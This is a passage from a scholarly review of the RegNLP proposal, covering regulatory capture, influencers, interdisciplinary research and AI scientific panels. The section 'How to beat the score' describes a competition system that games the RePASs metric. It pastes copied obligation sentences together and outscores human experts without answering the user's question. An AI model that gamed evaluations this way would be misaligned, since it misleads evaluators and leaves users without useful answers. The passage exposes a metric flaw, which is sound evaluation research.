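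They tested for "information capture", in which a well-resourced group gains an advantage by sending a regulator more technical material than others can match. Because businesses cited less, the researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone give industry this advantage. They pointed out that industry also has lobbyists, media attention and invitations to testify.

This is good evidence about citations but weaker evidence about information, because a company can fill 30 pages with technical claims about its own product without citing anyone. Tran and colleagues also compared comments of equal length and excluded appended reports, whereas the theory is largely about volume. They couldn't tell what effect any citation had on an agency, partly because many of the dockets haven't yet led to a regulation.

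Their results on self-citation come closest to testing Goanta and colleagues' wider definition. More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of these, 13 were civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that any risk of information capture from comments lies with a small set of organisations, not with industry as a whole. That fits the 2023 view that civil society and academia can also cause information capture. But self-citation may also be innocent, since an organisation with a lot of relevant research will naturally cite it.

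Civil society groups cite many kinds of source, so Tran and colleagues call them "honest brokers", who keep a range of policy options open. This seems too generous. An advocacy group can cite a statute, a news story and three journal articles to support a single policy, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't record which policies the comments favoured.

### Science influencers

Goanta and colleagues' most original claim is that science influencers, people whose social media following gives their scientific views unusual reach, might capture regulation in two ways. The first is persuasion through visibility. For example, a minister's adviser might see a study because someone with 500,000 followers posted it, perhaps with the name of a famous university attached, and never hear of a better study by a team that nobody follows. People who are already popular also tend to attract more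 attention. The second way is by amplifying polarised debates. If rival groups of researchers argue loudly about the future of AI, politicians may feel they have to act at once, without taking the time to collect evidence.

The persuasion route requires policymakers to look at social media. As evidence that they do, Goanta and colleagues cite the 2023 *Digital News Report* of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University. They write that it shows politicians paying more attention to Twitter than to any other platform in every country studied. But the report is a survey of news audiences. According to the Reuters Institute's *Here's what our research says about news audiences on Twitter*, people treat Twitter, more than other platforms, as a place to get news about politics, including from politicians. Goanta and colleagues therefore seem to have reversed the finding,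 which concerns the attention that users pay to politicians. Politicians may well pay most attention to Twitter, but this survey can't establish that.

In its summary, the institute also cites some evidence of like-minded political communities on Twitter, but adds that worries about one-sided exposure may be overstated because users probably come across more diverse news and perspectives than they otherwise would. That research predates the platform's more recent changes.

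In their limitations section, Goanta and colleagues describe existing knowledge of influencers' effect on regulation and public policy as "modest" and present their argument as the start of a discussion.

Wei and colleagues provide some support. They cite the 2023 paper when they describe status as a channel of cultural capture, and again when an AI ethics researcher describes how companies promote the views of a "big-wig influencer" who may not understand the technology. Other interviewees said that executives dismiss outside experts as "old", and that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Fame does seem to matter, but most of these examples are about people who are famous because they run AI companies, or whom AI companies choose to promote. None of the study's published examples clearly involves a scientist who built a following independently.

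Tran and colleagues' data provide a little evidence against the persuasion route, although the researchers weren't looking for it and don't cite the 2023 paper. Of the 26,540 citations they classified, 276 were to social media posts, or about 1%. Commenters cited almost 13 times as many news articles. People who write long comments to US agencies evidently don't think posts are worth citing to a regulator. They may still have found the studies they cite through social media, and officials can read posts that no commenter mentions. The short comments excluded from the data, which mostly came from individuals, might also cite different sources.

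Influencers may have a third route, which Goanta and colleagues didn't consider. They can get their followers to take part in the formal process. In 2025 the European Commission asked for views on its planned Digital Fairness Act and received 4,325 responses, about 14 times as many as for the AI Act. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, including Goanta and Spanakis, 2026) presents a tool built to analyse these responses. Some of them raised Stop Killing Games, a campaign by the YouTuber Ross Scott to keep video games playable after their publishers shut down the servers. Whether this is capture or ordinary democratic participation again depends on the definition of capture.

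A proper test of the persuasion route would compare the research that officials use with research of similar quality that got less attention online. None of these studies does that. They also don't test the claim that online quarrels hurry governments into regulating. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried instead that there would be too little regulation, and the most common narrative in the articles that Birhane and colleagues analyzed was an argument against more regulation. But both teams set out to study industry, which usually has reasons to want less regulation, and neither looked for a rule that a government had rushed because researchers were fighting on Twitter.

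## The proposed field and what became of it

Goanta and colleagues propose RegNLP as the remedy for both careless work on risk and a debate that a few visible voices dominate. In this field, researchers from several disciplines would agree on standards for their methods and bring their findings to regulators in an organised way. The proposal is about a page long and leaves most practical details open.

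### What the field would require

Goanta and colleagues warn that interest in a neighbouring field isn't expertise, and suggest that NLP researchers who want to write about regulation find co-authors who study it. Suppose a team wants to know whether chatbots should have to warn users about invented answers. An NLP researcher can measure how often the warning appears and how often the answers are wrong. A regulation scholar is more likely to know that people often ignore mandatory warnings, and to ask whether reading one changed anybody's behaviour.

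A paper written jointly by a legal scholar and a computer scientist may do little for one of them, because law faculties usually reward articles in law journals and computer science departments reward conference papers. Goanta and colleagues admit that multidisciplinary work has "cultural, managerial and economic implications" that they don't discuss, and they count this as the most important limitation of their paper. It is a serious omission. Academics have been calling for multidisciplinary work for decades, so a lack of proposals was probably never the main obstacle.

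Some of this contact already existed in 2023, though it did not amount to a field. Goanta and colleagues point to FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that brings several disciplines together and often includes NLP research. *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024) records a one-day meeting of 27 scholars and digital rights advocates in July 2023, before the RegNLP paper appeared. They discussed truthfulness, privacy and market concentration, and each discussion began with one expert from computer science and one from law or policy.

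Shared methods matter most in peer review. An NLP conference might, for example, receive a study based on interviews with 17 policy experts. A reviewer used to large datasets might reject it because 17 is a small number, or accept it without noticing that the questions were leading. Goanta and colleagues worry more about the second mistake, which lets through work that interests everyone but wouldn't satisfy a specialist in the method. To prevent it, the conference would need a reviewer from each discipline whose methods the study uses, and a chair who takes their objections seriously.

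"Harmonized" is a slightly unfortunate word, since Goanta and colleagues also want a diverse range of methods. They seem to mean that researchers should agree on what good work looks like for each method. They also expect NLP tools to help review large bodies of research, as software later helped screen thousands of papers for the AI Risk Repository. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) is close to what they had in mind. It combines criteria and expert judgement from policy analysis with text-processing methods that can handle large document collections, on the grounds that neither tradition alone can compare AI governance proposals well enough.

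Goanta and colleagues base their idea of participation in regulation on the "trusted flagger" in the EU's Digital Services Act. A national regulator can give this status to an organisation that is good at spotting illegal content, and online platforms must then deal with its reports first. Goanta and colleagues say only that RegNLP communities could have similar new roles. One can imagine a regulator certifying a university group to test chatbots for dangerous medical advice and requiring developers to answer the group's reports within 30 days. That would require a law creating the status, a regulator willing to withdraw it, and funding that doesn't come from the developers.

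The analogy is imperfect, though, because a trusted flagger reports content that the law already forbids, while many risks of language models have no legal threshold. The university group would therefore partly be deciding how much risk is too much. That is a political decision, and anyone hoping to influence regulation would want to join the group.

### The evidence of a gap

Goanta and colleagues give two figures to show that other fields need RegNLP too. In 2019, researchers published only 12 articles on AI in public policy and administration. A "quick search" of *Regulation & Governance*, a leading journal in regulation studies, produced 18 results, one of which discussed the risks of AI.

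These figures are weak evidence for the paper's main complaint, that NLP researchers ignore scholars of government. They suggest instead that those scholars wrote little about AI. The 2019 figure also predates ChatGPT by three years. And Goanta and colleagues don't give the search terms they used for the journal, although they criticise Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of risks for lacking a systematic search.

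Another paper at the same conference, *The Law and NLP* (Mahari, Ash and colleagues, 2023), provided better evidence. Mahari and colleagues read 171 papers that cited a well-known 2020 overview of NLP for legal work, and classified each by where it appeared and where its authors worked. Only 10% were mainly interdisciplinary, and only one was a law review article. The most common task was predicting court judgments, the subject of 20% of the papers.

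Mahari and colleagues explain why that popularity is a problem. Researchers usually take the facts of a case from the judge's opinion and train a model to predict the outcome. But the judge writes the opinion with the outcome in mind, so its account of the facts already favours that outcome. Few lawyers need such a tool anyway. In a survey of more than 50 senior attorneys from 17 countries, reviewing and drafting documents were much more pressing needs. A lawyer on the team could have pointed this out before anyone trained a model, which is a more concrete argument for joint work than any Goanta and colleagues make.

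The 10% figure probably exaggerates the divide, because the 2020 overview appeared at an NLP conference and NLP researchers were always going to cite it most. Mahari and colleagues want NLP researchers to build tools that give more people access to legal help, since about 92% of the civil legal problems of low-income Americans get inadequate help or none. Goanta and colleagues instead want researchers to make better claims about risk. People who build a tool find out fairly quickly whether lawyers use it, but people who estimate risks more carefully may never find out whether their work helped a regulator make a better decision.

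It isn't clear that collaboration between fields has improved since the proposal. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) reports that teams made up only of computer scientists produce a growing share of research on AI and society. Computer scientists have become more interested in social questions, as Goanta and colleagues noticed, but they often study them without colleagues from other fields.

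### Another field with the same abbreviation

Within a year, "RegNLP" had a second meaning. In *RIRAG*, Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) use it for Regulatory NLP, which they describe as a recent multidisciplinary field that makes regulatory rules easier to find and interpret. Their typical user is a compliance officer at a bank who wants to know what to do about a suspicious transaction. Unlike the 2023 proposal, which was about how to regulate language models, Regulatory NLP uses them to help companies follow regulations of any kind.

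*RIRAG* cites three papers by Chalkidis, one of them written with Aletras, but not the paper in which they and their colleagues proposed RegNLP. The shared abbreviation may well be a coincidence, since it is an obvious way to combine "regulation" and "NLP".

Gokhan and colleagues built a dataset called ObliQA from 40 documents issued by Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own regulator. The documents contain about 640,000 words, and converting them to a common format took more than 300 hours. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote questions about the obligations in them, and a second model removed passages that didn't fit their questions. This left 27,869 questions, about three quarters of which concern a single passage. Experts from the free zone checked 991 of the questions, found all of them realistic, and judged 87% of the accompanying passages relevant.

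A system that answers these questions has to find the right passages and then write an answer. To grade the answers, Gokhan and colleagues invented a score called RePASs, which has three components:

- **Entailment (E):** for each sentence of the answer, a model estimates how likely it is that some sentence in the passages supports it. E is the average over the answer.
- **Contradiction (C):** the same calculation, for the likelihood that a sentence in the passages contradicts the answer.
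- **Obligation coverage (O):** the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer includes.

The score is (E − C + O + 1) / 3. Adding 1 and dividing by 3 keeps it between 0 and 1. When Gokhan and colleagues tried it on answers from the financial centre's experts, E was 0.7639, C was 0.3336 and O was 1, which gives a score of about 0.81. GPT-4's answers, written from passages that a search program had found, scored 0.47.

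An answer unrelated to the passages would still score about 0.33 under this formula. It would not follow from the passages, contradict them or cover any obligation, so E, C and O would all be close to 0. GPT-4's 0.47 is therefore even less impressive than it looks.

### How to beat the score

*The First Workshop on Regulatory NLP* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025, contains 18 papers from a one-day meeting in Abu Dhabi. Most were entries in a competition to answer ObliQA-style questions. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes three systems entered in the competition, including one designed to exploit the scoring method.

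RePASs relies on a model that picks out the sentences that state obligations. Chasandras and colleagues ran this model on the passages their system had retrieved, pasted the selected sentences together and submitted them as the answer. This scored 0.947, a result they call "perfect" in their introduction and well above the 0.859 they list for human experts (the figure in *RIRAG* is 0.81). Two other teams scored higher, at 0.973 and 0.971, and Chasandras and colleagues suspect that any system that beats the experts may be gaming the score.

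The trick works because a copied sentence is bound to agree with its source, and a list of all the obligations is bound to cover them. The formula does not include the user's question. If a compliance officer asked how soon she must report a suspicious payment, a page of accurate rules on record-keeping and staff training could still get an excellent score.

Systems designed to give useful answers scored lower. When Chasandras and colleagues had a language model reword each obligation as part of an answer, the text became more readable but the score fell to 0.562, below the 0.583 of the organisers' GPT-4o baseline. Their best system of this kind scored 0.639. It wrote several answers, kept the one with the highest RePASs score, and then revised it to remove contradictions and add missing obligations.

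This illustrates the problem with methods that Goanta and colleagues described, but their remedy would only partly have solved it. Gokhan and colleagues did work with experts on the regulations, who checked questions and supplied model answers. But *RIRAG* reports no test of the score on deliberately bad answers, which would probably have exposed the flaw. Computer scientists exposed it by attacking a measure that other computer scientists had built. Shared standards for testing a measure would have helped more here than adding another discipline to the team.

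The workshop did have links to the 2023 proposal. None of the proposal's five authors was on the programme committee, but Thales Bertaglia was, and he later worked with Goanta and Spanakis on the tool for analysing responses to the EU's Digital Fairness Act consultation. At least two of the committee's 21 members were legal scholars. The organisers invited interdisciplinary position papers in the call on the RegNLP website, though none of the 18 titles suggests a paper on how to regulate AI. RegNLP's *The First Workshop on Regulatory Natural Language Processing* lists an invited speaker from Abu Dhabi Global Market, which had also provided data, annotations and a grant. In that respect Regulatory NLP came closer to working with a regulator than most research on the risks of language models does, though the regulator was interested in compliance with its own rules.

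### Where the idea went

Citations are a poor guide to the proposal's influence. Chasandras and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as their source for the term RegNLP, but they use the term for answering compliance questions and don't discuss the proposal's idea. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also lists the 2023 paper among its references. It addresses who should control AI through social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

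Later researchers have taken up the paper's account of capture more than its proposed field. Wei and colleagues cited the account in their study of industry influence, and in May 2026 Chalkidis and Søgaard applied it to the priorities of AI safety research. They argue that the companies that build generative AI strongly influence which risks everyone else studies. Academics, they say, follow the industry's agenda because the companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent. They call this "academic research capture" and suggest it as one of five reasons why so few researchers at technical conferences study addiction to chatbots or deskilling, the gradual loss of skills that people hand over to AI.

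To count the papers on each topic, they listed terms, such as "deskill" and "offload" for deskilling or "addictive" and "over-reliance" for addiction, and searched for them in papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main NLP conferences. For 2025 they found 10 papers on threats to thinking and mental health, none of them about deskilling, compared with more than 2,000 on AI safety in general.

Nobody checked the results paper by paper, which is a weakness. Chalkidis and Søgaard checked the matches by hand when they searched companies' technical documents, but there were too many conference papers for that, so they narrowed the search terms after looking through the results. Narrow terms miss relevant papers. The published keyword list omits "sycophancy", for instance, although they consider a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users to be one cause of addiction. Still, the number is so small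 that the conclusion would hold even if the error were large. If the search had missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true total would be 100, or at most 5% of the safety papers.

Capture may not explain the number. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that their five reasons rest heavily on their own perception, and this step of their argument involves no regulator, so it isn't regulatory capture in the 2023 sense. A simpler explanation is that much of the research on these harms appears outside AI conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study in a *Lancet* journal that found doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure to AI assistance, and a study of AI friendship apps in *Psychology & Marketing*. If AI researchers aren't reading this work by doctors and psychologists, that supports the 2023 complaint about disciplines ignoring each other better than it supports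 the complaint about capture.

A multidisciplinary venue may not be enough to change this. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched FAccT papers and found that information hazards, such as false statements by chatbots, dominated there too. Both are researchers at the University of Copenhagen who describe their expertise as LLM development. They recommend regulation and usage limits, and say expertise from cognition and mental health scholars is "paramount", but they didn't follow the 2023 advice to write with a regulation scholar.

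Most of the work that best fits the original proposal doesn't use the name RegNLP. Examples include Tran and colleagues' analysis of comments to US agencies and Goanta and Spanakis' consultation tool. Both apply NLP to a real regulatory process and could help officials see who is telling them what.

### Scientific panels

When Goanta and colleagues posted their paper, governments had no regular international assessment of AI risks to consult. Less than a month later, the countries at the Bletchley Park summit backed one. The International AI Safety Report came out in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and roughly 100 experts contributed. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel. The experts summarise the evidence and say where it is uncertain, but they don't recommend particular policies.

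This achieves much of what Goanta and colleagues wanted from participation in regulation. A minister's adviser can now start from a long review of the research instead of relying on whatever is popular on social media. It does less for representation, because governments nominated the panel and the "silent majority" of NLP researchers had no more say than before. Bengio had also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Scholars of government and law do take part. The senior advisers for the 2025 edition included Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford who studies digital government, and the technology lawyer Lee Tiedrich, though AI researchers outnumbered them.

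The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution asks that they come from a range of disciplines and regions. Its reports, too, are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

Neither body resembles a trusted flagger, because neither can make a regulator look into a particular model. The EU's AI Act comes closer, with a scientific panel of independent experts who can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk. The Commission can then investigate. The experts need technical knowledge, but they also need to judge how serious a risk must be to justify an alert, and regulation scholars have studied such questions for decades.

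Summarising evidence also differs from finding out what researchers agree on. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that one of the largest AI conferences should do the second. The author thanks Bengio for helping to build the "research-policy interface for AI", but evidently thinks it is still incomplete. A conference with thousands of participants could represent ordinary AI researchers better than a panel that governments nominate, but the regulation scholars whom Goanta and colleagues wanted to bring in would mostly be absent.
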